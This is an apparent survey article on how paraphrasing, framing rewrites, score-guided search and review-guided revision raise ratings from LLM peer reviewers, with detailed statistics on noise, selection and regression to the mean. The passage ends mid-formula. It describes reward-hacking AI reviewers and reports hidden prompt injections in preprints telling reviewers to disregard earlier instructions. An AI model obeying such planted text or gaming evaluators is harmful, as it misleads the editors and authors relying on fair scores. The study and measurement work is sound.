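# Rewriting Text to Raise Scores from LLM Evaluators: Generic Paraphrase and Feedback-Guided Revision

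## LLM evaluators, scores and kinds of rewriting

People now use large language models (LLMs) to mark essays, sort job applications, assess research papers and rate the answers of other models. A model used this way is called an LLM evaluator, or LLM judge. Given instructions for judging, it scores a text or chooses between two texts.

An LLM evaluator's score can change when somebody rewords the text, even if the content stays the same. Authors therefore have a reason to reword, and another LLM can do it for them. Most of the direct evidence on how much rewording can change scores comes from scientific peer review, where experimenters in 2025 and 2026 had public rubrics, public submissions and human ratings.

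### From a paper to a score

An AI reviewer is an LLM evaluator that writes a peer review of a paper and gives it a rating. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a representative one, which follows the rating scale of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. The model receives a paper as a PDF and a long prompt that tells it to act as an expert reviewer for a leading AI conference with an acceptance rate of about 30%. It fills in a form by summarising the paper, grading soundness, presentation and contribution from 1 to 4, and listing strengths, weaknesses and questions. Then it picks one of six overall ratings: 1 (strong reject), 3 (reject), 5 (just below the acceptance threshold), 6 (just above it), 8 (accept) or 10 (strong accept). The output has a fixed format so that a program can extract the rating.

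The LLM generates the overall rating rather than calculating it from the three smaller grades. Each piece of its output depends on all the text before it, so the rating depends on the manuscript, the rubric and the criticisms the model has just written. The model also samples its output, so a second run on the same paper can give a different rating. Kaneko (2026), in *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, averaged eight ratings per version to get a finer-grained score.

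Two of the three smaller grades, soundness and contribution, concern the research. Only presentation concerns the writing. ICLR draws a similar line for its human reviewers, who have to ask whether the paper supports its claims and whether the work is significant. But the AI reviewer has nothing except the manuscript from which to judge any of this. A sentence that describes a result more confidently is part of the input for the soundness grade as much as for the presentation grade. (A human reviewer is in much the same position, with the difference that he or she may know the field's laboratories, methods and habits of exaggeration.)

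Ratings also depend heavily on the model and the prompt. Li and colleagues had five models rate the same 120 ICLR submissions. Under one standard prompt, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite gave the original papers an average of 7.7, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 gave them 5.2. A stricter prompt, under which the reviewer starts at 3 and goes higher only on concrete evidence, lowered ratings by an average of 1.36 points. A score therefore means little unless the evaluator and prompt are known, and both have to stay the same when comparing two versions of a paper.

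### Where AI reviewers are in use

The largest deployment so far was at AAAI-26, a major AI conference. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the pilot, in which all 22,977 papers that entered full review in the main track received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The system assessed each paper in five stages (story, presentation, evaluations, correctness, significance), with a code interpreter and web search available in some. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. The whole run took less than a day and cost under a dollar a paper.

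These AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human reviewers, but committee members could consider them in their decisions. In a voluntary survey with 5,834 responses, participants preferred the AI reviews to the human ones on six of nine criteria, including detecting technical errors. Only 13.8% of the committee members who answered said that the AI review had changed their view of the paper. Because the AAAI reviews had no scores, the ratings in rewriting experiments come from AI reviewers that researchers set up themselves, and a higher score in such an experiment does not show that an AAAI decision would change.

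Conferences have continued in this direction, mostly with the same caution. AAAI is again adding one "AI-generated, non-decisional review" to two others in the first phase of its next edition. In a 2026 experiment, NeurIPS randomly assigned reviewers to work without an LLM, with open-ended LLM help, or with more structured LLM help. ICML gave authors AI feedback on drafts of about 4,500 papers before its 2026 deadline and did not show that feedback to reviewers.

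LLM scores do reach conferences unofficially, when reviewers let a model write their reviews. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) uses labels from an AI-text detector that marked 15,899 of the 75,800 reviews of ICLR 2026 submissions, or 21%, as AI-generated. ICLR reviews include ratings as well as written comments.

LLMs now write good reviews of papers. In October 2026, King and Worthington's *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* compared reviews by Claude Opus 4.8 with 134 reviews by well-paid human experts on the same papers. The AI reviews did better on every measure and made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate. This comparison covered comments on one version of each paper, not whether ratings stay the same when the wording changes. A reviewer could write excellent comments and still give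 ratings that shift with the wording.

### Four kinds of rewriting

Experimenters have reworded papers in quite different ways, often under the same name. These methods can be sorted by what the rewriter may change and what information the rewriter has from the evaluator.

| Kind of rewriting | What may change | Information from the evaluator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generic paraphrase | Wording; the meaning stays | None |
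| Framing rewrite | How assertively, broadly or prominently the text presents its findings; the findings stay | None |
| Score-guided search | Wording; the meaning stays | Numerical scores of earlier versions |
| Review-guided revision | Wording, emphasis, order and discussion; the evidence stays | Written comments, often with the rating attached |

Take an invented sentence from an abstract:

> We test a caching method on three translation datasets and find that it cuts running time by 18% on average, with no measurable loss of accuracy on two of them.

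A generic paraphrase says the same thing in other words. Kaneko's prompt for this asks for little more than a paraphrase that keeps the original meaning, and the result might be:

> Our caching method lowers average running time by 18% on three translation datasets, and accuracy does not measurably fall on two of them.

A framing rewrite keeps the numbers and changes the stance. Li and colleagues defined six dimensions of framing, drawing on the guidelines that conferences give to reviewers, and had LLMs push each one in both directions. Along the dimension of novelty and claims, the assertive and the cautious version could run:

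> Our caching method cuts the average running time of translation by 18% across three datasets, with no measurable loss of accuracy on two of them.

> A caching method reduced running time by 18% on average in tests on three translation datasets. We did not measure a loss of accuracy on two of the datasets.

The rewriter here may know what reviewers in general care about. It has seen nothing that this particular evaluator produced.

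In score-guided search the rewriter does see something, though only numbers. Kaneko's procedure generates eight paraphrases of the abstract, puts each into the paper, has the AI reviewer rate the result, and shows the eight paraphrases with their scores to the rewriter, which then has to produce versions likely to score higher. This continues for 32 steps, and the best-scoring version of the whole run wins. Suppose the paraphrases of our sentence that opened with the 18% averaged 5.4 and those that opened with the datasets averaged 4.9. Later candidates would drift towards something like this:

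> Our caching method cuts running time by 18% on average on three translation datasets, with no measurable loss of accuracy on two of them.

Nobody in the loop has to know why that version does better, or whether there is a reason at all.

Review-guided revision works from prose. Baumann and colleagues gave an LLM a paper's source file together with the AI review of that paper and asked for a rewrite, once. Other experimenters repeat the cycle of review and revision over several rounds. If the review complained that the abstract is silent about accuracy on the third dataset, and a table in the paper already gives the figure, the rewriter could answer:

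> Our caching method cuts running time by 18% on average over three translation datasets, with a loss of 0.4 points of accuracy on one and no measurable loss on the other two.

The evidence in the paper has not changed, but the abstract now contains a fact that a reader previously had to look up.

Experiments vary widely in how strictly they hold a paper's content fixed. Kaneko changed only the abstract and discarded any rewrite that fell below a threshold of semantic similarity to the original or read much less naturally. Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, divided the paper into three zones. The rewriter could rewrite the abstract, introduction, related work, discussion and conclusion, and could rephrase descriptions of methods and analyses of results if it kept their factual content. It could not change data, tables, figures, equations or proofs. Li and colleagues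 let the rewriter change nearly all the prose, including captions, but told it to preserve the science and automatically checked items such as citations, labels and code. Baumann and colleagues set even looser limits and found that some rewrites contained interpretations with no basis in the experiments.

Looser limits on rewriting make a score gain harder to interpret, because the new version may make a stronger claim. For example, "Makes translation faster with no loss of accuracy" would be shorter and more impressive than any of the versions above, but false. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026) makes a distinction worth keeping between overclaiming and rephrasing that preserves meaning, treating overclaiming as a separate strategy.

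Some systems combine more than one of the four kinds of rewriting. Yang and colleagues' system revises in response to written comments, but it accepts a new version only if the ratings and tone of the new reviews pass a test, so it also involves a good deal of search.

### Measuring the result

The basic measure is the score gain, which is a text's score after rewriting minus its score before, from the same evaluator under the same prompt. Experimenters usually report the mean gain over many papers. The success rate is the share of texts whose scores rise by at least a set amount. Yang and colleagues require a gain of at least one point. The weak-accept share is the share of evaluations with a rating of 6 or more. Li and colleagues chose this threshold because a 6 means just good enough in the rubric, and they note that accepted ICLR 2026 papers had an average reviewer rating of 5.39.

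Five invented papers show how the measures come apart:

| Paper | Before | After | Score gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 | 5 | +2 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| C | 5 | 6 | +1 |
| D | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| E | 8 | 6 | −2 |

The mean score gain is only 0.2 points. The success rate is 40% because A and C rose by at least a point, and E's fall does not affect this rate. The weak-accept share rises from 40% to 60% because C crossed the threshold. Paper A gained twice as much as C but is still below it.

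The same thing happens with real papers. Li and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite their 120 papers with all six kinds of favourable framing at once. When GPT-5.5 reviewed the results under the standard prompt, the mean rating rose by only 0.09 points and the weak-accept share by 10.8 percentage points. With Qwen 3.5 Flash as the reviewer, the mean rose more, by 0.46 points, but the weak-accept share rose less, by 5.8 percentage points. The original ratings explain part of this difference. GPT-5.5 had given 48 of the originals a 5, just below the weak-accept threshold of 6. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had already given 118 of the 120 originals a 6 or better, so its weak-accept share could not have risen by more than 1.7 percentage points.

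The size of a one-point increase also depends on the scale. It is large on the five-point scales of ACL and ICML, two of the five conferences whose rubrics Kaneko used, and smaller on ICLR's. ICLR's scale has six values, and a single rating on it cannot rise by less than a point. With one review per version, any increase therefore counts as a success, even one that a second run on the original text would have produced.

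### Rewriting and hidden instructions

A cruder way to influence an AI reviewer is to hide instructions to it in the paper. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports that an audit in July 2025 found 18 preprints with such instructions, often in white or microscopic type. The practice has continued. In November 2026, Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) described a case found by Nick Brown, a researcher who looks for misconduct in published work. A figure in a preprint contained an instruction, in tiny letters the same colour as the graph, to disregard all earlier instructions and write a balanced but ultimately good review. Brown had searched the PDF for the word "Ignore". The text box is missing from the journal version.

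Venues forbid hidden prompts. The ICML 2026 call for papers, which Baumann and colleagues quote, allows authors to write with the help of LLMs, but papers containing hidden prompts can be rejected without review. Rewriting is permitted, at least as long as authors stand behind the text's claims. Every word of a rewritten paper is visible to human readers and addressed to them, and searching for suspicious phrases won't reveal the rewriting.

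Hidden instructions and paraphrasing also test different things. A model that follows a hidden instruction has failed to separate the document from its own instructions, but it may still rate papers well when they contain no such instruction. Kaneko excluded hidden instructions for this reason. If a paraphrase that makes the same claims gets a higher rating, the model's judging is flawed.

### What a gain leaves open

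If a paper's score rises from 5 to 6 after a review-guided revision, the feedback may not be the cause. Unlike in a simple paraphrase, an LLM has usually gone over the paper more than once, has had more freedom to change it, and may have produced several versions, of which only the best was kept. Any of these differences could raise the score even without the reviewer's comments. A fair test needs a control such as an unguided second pass, in which the LLM rewrites the paper again without seeing any feedback.

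The other question is whether the paper got better. A rubric that grades presentation should reward clearer writing, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. They object to a systematic rise in the perceived scientific value of work that has not changed. In the caching example, the revision that reports the 0.4-point loss gives the reader useful information, so a higher rating would be defensible. The assertive version only states the same facts more confidently. Both revisions could raise the paper's score by the same amount, from 5 to 6.

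## Separating a real score change from noise and selection

An LLM's ratings vary from run to run, so a rewritten paper can get a higher score even if the rewriting had no effect. The new score may be high by chance, the original score may have been low by chance, or the experimenter may have kept only the highest-scoring of many versions.

### Scoring the same text again

In October 2026, Zongrui Yang's group at the University of Auckland published a direct test of this noise. Each AI reviewer rated 200 papers from ICLR 2025 and 2026 ten times under identical conditions, for nearly 14,000 reviews in all. Voss (2026), in *56.5% Score Drift*, reports that the steadiest model, OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5% of the papers. The score drifted for the other 43.5%, so the title has the figure backwards. For GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna, the share of papers with identical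 scores was in the low thirties percent. Depending on the model, 91.5% to 100% of papers stayed within one point across all ten runs.

Requiring ten identical scores in a row is a strict test. If a model gave every paper its usual score 94.5% of the time, only about 57% of papers would get the same score all ten times. In a before-and-after comparison with one review of each version, the same model would give different scores to about one unchanged paper in ten. In practice, score changes probably cluster in papers that fall between two ratings.

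The standard deviation is more useful for calculations. It is roughly how far a single review typically falls from the average of many reviews of the same text. *Style over Substance?* (2026) estimated it from ten reviews of each of ten ICLR papers. It was about 0.5 rating points for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 VL, 0.85 for GLM4.7 and 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The examples below mostly use a standard deviation of 1 point, which is high but not extreme by these figures.

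How much the noise matters also depends on how widely the evaluator's scores vary between papers. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the total variation in scores that comes from differences between papers rather than between runs, so 1 means perfect repeatability. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, rate the abstracts of 11,513 papers three times. The standard deviation was only 0.227 points, but the ICC was a poor 0.417 because the model gave nearly all the papers similar scores. Exam scores can be much more repeatable. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), two runs of Claude Opus 4.6 on 15 handwritten university exams had an ICC of 0.96, and no exam crossed a grade boundary, but the ICC for the one drawing question was 0.52. Both runs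 were also more generous than the human grader, so a repeatable score can still be wrong.

An evaluator's scores can be repeatable simply because it uses so little of its scale. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had twenty recent models review ICLR 2027 submissions on the conference's new four-point scale. They gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of 475 reviews, and GPT-6.1 Sol gave 23 of 24 papers a 2. Such a rating will seldom change when the model reviews a paper again, even if the paper has improved.

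### One-point gains by chance

The success rate is especially sensitive to this noise. If the original and the rewrite each receive three reviews, and each review's score has a standard deviation of 1 point, each average has a standard deviation of 1/√3, or 0.58 points. The difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of √(1/3 + 1/3), or 0.82 points. A one-point gain is then 1.22 standard deviations above zero, so under a normal distribution, 11% of rewrites that do not affect the expected score would still gain at least one point.

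The same calculation gives these chance success rates for other amounts of noise and numbers of reviews:

| Standard deviation of one review | 1 review per version | 3 reviews per version | 8 reviews per version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 points | 8% | 0.7% | below 0.1% |
| 1 point | 24% | 11% | 2% |
| 1.24 points | 28% | 16% | 5% |

These are approximations, since real ratings move in steps and some papers' ratings are much less stable than others. But they show that a 15% success rate could be strong evidence of a real score change with one reviewer and no evidence of one with another.

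Chance lowers scores by a point or more as often as it raises them, but the success rate doesn't include those drops. The mean score gain does, so repeat variation makes it less precise but doesn't inflate it. Li and colleagues' experiment used 120 papers, mostly with one AI review per manuscript. If repeat scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, noise alone would move the mean gain by about 0.13 points in either direction. With GPT-5.5 as the reviewer and a standard deviation of 0.5, that falls to about 0.065. The 0.09-point gain that GPT-5.5 gave to Claude Opus 4.8's all-in-one rewrites is therefore hard to tell from zero. The 0.46-point gain from Qwen 3.5 Flash is much too large to be this kind of noise, unless that model's scores vary extremely between repeat reviews.

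Yang and colleagues collected three independent reviews of each paper to measure repeat variation before interpreting their gains. They calculated the standard deviation within papers and concluded that the gains from their revisions far exceeded it. This is good evidence against chance variation as the explanation when scores are unselected. But their system accepts a new version only if its reviews pass a test, and selecting versions by their scores creates a different problem.

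### Keeping the best of many versions

When an experimenter generates many versions of a text and keeps the one with the highest score, its score will tend to be too high by luck. This selection effect can be large even when the experimenter averages several reviews.

Imagine 256 versions of a paper, all equally good, with eight reviews of each. (Kaneko's search, with eight paraphrases at each of 32 steps, is this size.) Write the average score of version *i* as

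x_i = q + e_i

where q is the score that all the versions would get from an unlimited number of reviews, and e_i is the error left after averaging eight of them. If one review has a standard deviation of 1 point, e_i has a standard deviation of 1/√8, or 0.354 points.

The errors average zero over all 256 versions, but the highest of them is well above zero. For 256 independent draws from a normal distribution, the highest is on average 2.83 standard deviations above the mean. The expected score of the winner is therefore

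q + 2.83 × 0.354 = q + 1.00

The highest-scoring version appears a full point better than the original, although all the versions are equally good. The experimenter could have found the same one-point gain by submitting the unchanged original 256 times and keeping the highest score.

The apparent gain grows with the number of versions, though ever more slowly, and shrinks with the square root of the number of reviews:

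| Versions tried | 1 review each | 3 reviews each | 8 reviews each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 1.20 | 0.73 |
| 256 | 2.83 | 1.63 | 1.00 |

All the figures are proportional to the noise, so they halve for a reviewer with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Selection also raises the success rate. With a standard deviation of 1 point and three reviews per version, a single useless rewrite gains a point 11% of the time. If the rewriter produces five useless rewrites and keeps the best, the one it keeps gains a point just over 30% of the time.

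The calculation assumes that the errors of different versions are independent, equally large and roughly normal. Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. For example, a temporary change in how the provider runs the model could raise or lower all the scores together. An error shared equally by all versions doesn't affect which one scores highest, so only the part of the error that differs between versions creates a selection effect. If the errors of every pair of versions had a correlation of 0.5, the apparent gain in the example would fall from 1.00 to 0.71 points.

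Having the evaluator score the winner again, and counting only the new reviews, removes the bias. The errors in these reviews did not influence the choice of winner, so they average zero, the expected new score is q, and the apparent gain of one point disappears. Averaging all sixteen reviews, old and new, would leave half of the bias.

If some versions really do score better, that part of the gain will remain on fresh reviews. Suppose the true scores of the 256 versions vary with a standard deviation of 0.354, the same as the noise. The winner will then appear about 1.41 points better than the average version. Half of this is real and half is luck, so on fresh reviews the winner should still be ahead by about 0.7 points. The score should therefore drop on re-scoring even if the search worked, and the gain to report is the one measured on fresh reviews.

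### Papers that start with a low score

Selection can also happen before any rewriting. Authors are more likely to revise a paper and try again after a bad score than after a good one, and an experimenter may deliberately choose papers that an AI reviewer rejected. Some of these papers consistently get low scores from that reviewer, while others scored low partly through bad luck on that run. The bad luck usually doesn't repeat, so the group's average tends to rise on the next review even if the text hasn't changed, an effect called regression to the mean.

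Its size follows from the ICC. If papers' long-run scores and the noise are both roughly normal, then for an unchanged paper

expected second score = mean + ICC × (first score − mean)

where the mean is the average over all papers. With a mean of 5.5 and an ICC of 0.8, a paper that first scored 3 can expect 3.5 the second time. An ICC of 0.8 corresponds, for example, to noise with a standard deviation of 1 point and long-run scores with a standard deviation of 2. If an experimenter took the lowest-scoring quarter of such papers and had the same reviewer rate them again without any changes, their average would rise by nearly 0.6 points. At GPT-4o-mini's ICC of 0.417, an unchanged paper would on average make up 58% of its distance from the mean.

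Li and colleagues' results fit the pattern that this predicts. One of their rewrites put more emphasis on comparisons and results that a paper already reported. Under the standard prompt, papers that the AI reviewer had first scored from 1 to 3 gained an average of 1.05 points after this rewrite, while those first scored from 8 to 10 lost 0.19. But the same single review usually determined a paper's group and served as its "before" score. An unluckily low review therefore both put a paper in the bottom group and enlarged its gain, so the difference between the groups doesn't by itself show that weak papers have the most to gain from better framing.

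Two other results in the paper make regression to the mean a plausible explanation for much of the pattern. In one, Opus 4.8 rewrote papers to either emphasise the evidence or play it down, and GPT-5.5 reviewed them. Papers in the lowest group gained 0.67 points from each version. If the emphasis had caused the gain, the version that played down the evidence should have gained less.

The other result comes from sorting the papers by human ratings. For rewrites that applied all the favourable kinds of framing together, the average changes were:

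| Rating of the original | Papers grouped by AI rating | Papers grouped by human rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 3 | +1.42 | +0.28 |
| 4 to 5 | +0.51 | +0.23 |
| 6 to 7 | +0.19 | +0.10 |
| 8 to 10 | −0.88 | +0.20 |

The steep decline in the first column nearly vanishes in the second. The group with the highest human ratings has fewer than five papers, so its figure means little. Human ratings do not depend on random variation in a single AI review, so grouping papers by them does not put the AI scores that were low by chance into the same group.

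This doesn't prove that the starting score is irrelevant. Human and AI reviewers disagree about many papers for reasons that would persist if the papers were reviewed again. If an AI reviewer consistently objects to how a paper presents its evidence, a rewrite could fix that, and the gain would appear when papers are grouped by AI score but not when they are grouped by human score. The scale also limits changes, since a score of 1 cannot fall and a score of 10 cannot rise. Li and colleagues say the pattern may partly reflect scale limits and regression to the mean. Reviewing each original twice would help settle the question, with the first score used to group the papers and the second used as the "before" score.

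Their overall averages do not have this problem, because they chose the 120 papers to cover the range of human ratings. Gains are unreliable for papers selected because the target reviewer, whose score is the outcome, had rated them low. The same applies to papers selected for being just under an acceptance threshold. If the threshold is 6, noise can raise a paper from 5 to 6 and get it accepted, but a paper that drops below 5 was already rejected, so a sample of 5s can only gain acceptances.

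### What a fair comparison needs

The most basic control is to score the original again, in the same period and as many times as the rewrite. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) used this control to test whether a paper's statement about its use of AI affects its rating. The study gave each of 150 ICLR 2027 submissions up to nine different statements, left the rest of the paper unchanged, and had each AI reviewer rate every version assigned to it twice. It then simulated a conference that accepts the 27.4% of papers with the best ratings, and changed the statement of one accepted paper at a time from no AI use to an AI agent having done much of the work. Some accepted papers would be rejected on a second review even with no change, so the study measured how many by using the second reviews of the unchanged papers. Where a reviewer had a statistically significant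 penalty for AI agents, the new statement led to the rejection of 8 to 18 percentage points more of the accepted papers than re-reviewing alone. In a rewriting experiment, the corresponding figure would be the rewrite's gain over the re-scored original.

The same version of the evaluator has to score both the draft and the revision. Providers replace models within months, and Guo found that switching versions can change scores by more than any plausible effect of rewriting. With the same prompt and a sample of 24 submissions, minus a few exclusions, Claude Opus 4.6 put 82% on the accept side of the scale and Opus 5.5 put 12% there. Running either version a second time moved only one paper across the line. Removing one sentence from the prompt, which reminded the reviewer that most submissions are not accepted, raised the share by 8 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model. If an author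 scores a draft in spring and the revision in autumn, the difference may come from a change of model rather than from the rewriting.

Methods also need the same number of attempts. If one method produces 256 candidates and another produces one, the first can gain up to a point in the example above just from having more candidates to choose from. A guided search should therefore be compared with an unguided search that tries as many versions and also keeps its best. *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026) does this for 24 papers. It compares an adaptive search, which uses earlier scores to decide what to try next, with a random search stopped at the same point, and also includes the original and a simply polished version. For review-guided revision, the number of passes matters too, so the control is an unguided second pass.

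Researchers can also create a selection effect by testing many kinds of rewriting on many reviewers and highlighting the largest gain. Leysen and colleagues tested each comparison, such as the AI-agent statement against the statement of no AI use, for every reviewer and setting. They treated all the tests of a comparison as one family and applied Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence when a family contains more tests. This limited the chance of even one false positive within a family to 5%.

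The final scores should come from fresh reviews that played no part in choosing the winner. This corrects for lucky scores, but not for an evaluator's consistent preferences. For example, a reviewer model may reliably give half a point more to abstracts that open with a number. A search for higher scores will then favor such abstracts, and the gain will persist however many fresh reviews the same model produces. The gain is real in that it is repeatable, but it may exist only for that model.

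So the comparison also needs an evaluator that the rewriter did not use. *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* uses DeepReviewer-14B, a model that writes reviews, to rate each of the four versions of its 24 papers twice. The standard deviation between reviews of the same text was 0.425 points. Across 24 papers, this variation alone would shift the average difference between two versions by only about 0.09 points.

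If a second evaluator also scores the rewrite higher, that is good evidence that the first evaluator's quirks did not cause the gain. The lack of a second gain is harder to interpret, because AI reviewers differ a great deal in their judgements. In Leysen and colleagues' experiment, the rank correlation between different models' ratings ranged from 0.15 to 0.66, where 1 would mean that the models ranked the papers in the same order. A second evaluator may also use so little of its scale that only a very large improvement would change its rating. Several outside evaluators are therefore better than one, provided that the experimenter chooses them before seeing which ones prefer the rewrite.

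## Generic paraphrase

An evaluator that judged only content would on average give a text and its generic paraphrase the same score. Any gain that remains after the controls above must come from the wording or from an unnoticed change in meaning.

### Checking that the meaning is the same

Most experimenters check that a paraphrase keeps the original meaning by comparing the two texts' embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model produces from a text, and texts with similar content get similar lists. Kaneko used BERTScore, which compares texts word by word, and required a score of at least 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match.

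Such measures are better at detecting a change of topic than a change in how firmly the authors stand behind a claim. Take two invented sentences:

> The speed-up may come from fewer memory reads.

> The speed-up comes from fewer memory reads.

The second sentence removes only the hedge, but that turns a guess about the cause into a finding. The finding would need measurements of memory reads to support it, and a reviewer could reasonably treat the two sentences differently. Other hedges carry almost no information. "We believe that our method is simple" can lose its first three words without harm.

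*Style over Substance?* shows that embedding similarity barely responds to hedging. Claude Opus 5 rewrote 504 ICLR 2026 papers in several styles, one of which raised the number of hedges from 1.5 to 13.6 per 1,000 words. The heavily hedged version had a similarity to the original of 0.998, compared with 0.999 for a version with hardly any hedges. On AlignScore, which measures factual consistency, the heavily hedged version scored 0.895 and the other scored 0.965. When the researchers removed the expressions of doubt and certainty, the heavily hedged version's AlignScore rose to 0.935.

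Three doctoral students also directly rated how well 64 of Kaneko's plain paraphrases preserved the meaning of the original abstracts, on a scale from 0 to 2, where 2 meant that every claim and detail was intact. Their averages were 1.8, 1.7 and 1.5. This implies that between a sixth and a third of all the ratings were below 2, so a model can alter some of the content even when it is only asked to paraphrase.

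A rewriter can add content too. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) gives an example of an LLM that was prompted only to polish a review but also inserted new technical information. To find such cases, the researchers asked Gemini whether each polished review contained technical information that the original lacked. Asking directly is probably a better test than a similarity threshold, since one added sentence hardly affects the similarity of two long texts.

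### Kaneko's paraphrase baseline

The best-known figures for plain paraphrase come from Kaneko's experiment, where it served as the baseline for a guided search. The papers were preprints in the format of a 2025 conference that had not accepted them, 128 per conference. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 reviewed each paper with its original abstract and with paraphrased ones. The averages for four of the conferences were:

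| Conference | Scale | Original | Paraphrase | Gain | Gain as share of the scale's range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NeurIPS | 1–6 | 2.3 | 2.5 | +0.2 | 4% |
| ICML | 1–5 | 1.9 | 2.3 | +0.4 | 10% |
| ICLR | 0–10 | 4.2 | 4.6 | +0.4 | 4% |
| AAAI | 1–8 | 3.0 | 3.5 | +0.5 | 7% |

All four gains are positive, but it is unclear what they measure. The baseline generated about 256 paraphrases per paper, as many as the guided search did, and Kaneko does not state how their scores were combined into one. Averaging them would avoid any selection effect, but if Kaneko took the highest, luck alone could explain the gains. With eight reviews per version and a standard deviation of 0.5 points between reviews, the best of 256 equally good abstracts would appear about half a point better than the original, which is more than the ICLR papers gained. The reported scores are averages over three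 reviewer runs. This would have removed the effect of luck if those runs were separate from the ones used to select the paraphrase, but Kaneko does not say whether they were.

A second problem is that the sample contains only papers that the AI reviewers had scored below half of the maximum, so regression to the mean could also raise their scores. With the mean of 5.5 and ICC of 0.8 from the earlier example, unchanged papers that first averaged 4.2 would average about 4.5 on a second review. That increase is more than half of the reported ICLR gain. This problem doesn't arise if the "original" scores came from a second round of reviews, but it is again unclear whether they did.

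Kaneko tested whether the guided search beat the originals and the paraphrases, but did not report a test of the paraphrases against the originals. Kaneko concludes that simple paraphrasing is ineffective compared with guided search, whose gains were several times larger. The baseline figures are compatible with either a small real effect or none.

### Rewording whole papers

*Style over Substance?* tests neutral rewording more cleanly. Opus 5 wrote two versions of each of the 504 papers. One had the wider vocabulary, more varied syntax and larger stock of academic phrases that linguists associate with native English speakers. The other had the narrower range typical of non-native writers but was still grammatical and publishable. Six AI reviewers rated both.

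The average ratings of the two versions never differed by more than about 0.1 points, and the difference was not statistically significant for any reviewer. Ratings of individual papers did change, however. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the noisiest of the six reviewers, rated 11.1% of the papers above the acceptance threshold only in the native-style version and 10.9% only in the non-native version. An author who saw one of these reversals might well have attributed it to the rewording.

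Three of the reviewers could tell the versions apart, so the null result can't be explained by the versions being too similar. When the researchers told these models to place substantial weight on linguistic style, GPT-5.5 gave the native-style version the higher score 6.8 times as often as the other version, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 4.3 times as often, and Gemini 2.2 times. With the ordinary prompt, the models also praised the presentation of native-style papers more often, but this praise had almost no correlation with the ratings.

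Both versions came from the same LLM, however, so the comparison can't show what happens when an LLM rewords a human's text. The evidence on that question is mixed. When Li and colleagues had LLMs change the vocabulary and syntax of whole papers, ratings changed by less than 0.02 points on average. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a simulation of research and peer review by LLMs, did find a gain. An LLM polished human-written ICLR submissions paragraph by paragraph while preserving content such as the reported results. The average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94 after the LLM had polished 40% of the text, just short of the simulation's acceptance threshold of 6. The researchers present this as a descriptive check rather than a full experiment, and it carries less weight than the two larger tests.

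### A taste for LLM-written text

Outside peer review, LLM evaluators can very strongly prefer LLM-written text. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, used 2,245 human-written résumés from before LLMs were widely used. They removed each résumé's opening summary and had an LLM write a new one from the remaining sections. The same LLM then chose the stronger of the two summaries without seeing the rest of the résumé.

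The larger models nearly always chose their own. Xu and colleagues report self-preference as a difference between two probabilities. If *p* is the probability that the evaluator chooses its own text, then

bias = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

so GPT-4o's bias of 82% means that it chose its own summary about 91% of the time. This is after statistical controls for length, tone, grammar and similarity to the rest of the résumé. For the other large models the bias was between 67% and just under 80%. To see what this might do to applicants, the researchers simulated shortlists of four from pools of ten, each made up of five candidates in two versions. Depending on the occupation, the LLM-written versions were 23% to 60% more likely to make the list.

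A summary written from scratch may contain different facts about the candidate. A second version of the experiment is closer to a paraphrase, because the LLM revised the existing summary for clarity and wording and had to preserve the candidate's experience and qualifications. The preference weakened, but for some models it was still above 90%, meaning they chose the revised text at least 95% of the time. Some of this preference may be deserved, since the prompt asked for clearer writing, but quality is unlikely to explain all of it. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B still consistently chose their own summaries when human annotators judged the human-written ones to be better.

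These results do not show that a model favours *its own* text, as the term self-preference implies. GPT-4o might choose GPT-4o's prose over a person's because it favours LLM prose in general. Xu and colleagues' comparisons between LLMs suggest this. GPT-4o chose DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own about 70% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 did favour its own summaries, but after the controls it chose them over GPT-4o's only about 56% of the time.

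An experiment by Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *AI-AI Bias*, makes it possible to separate the two preferences. Five models each wrote descriptions of 109 products, 100 research papers and 250 films, and each of the five then chose between every LLM description and a human one. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the public data by splitting the share of choices that went to the LLM text into parts:

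share_ij = μ + a_i + b_j + γ·[i = j]

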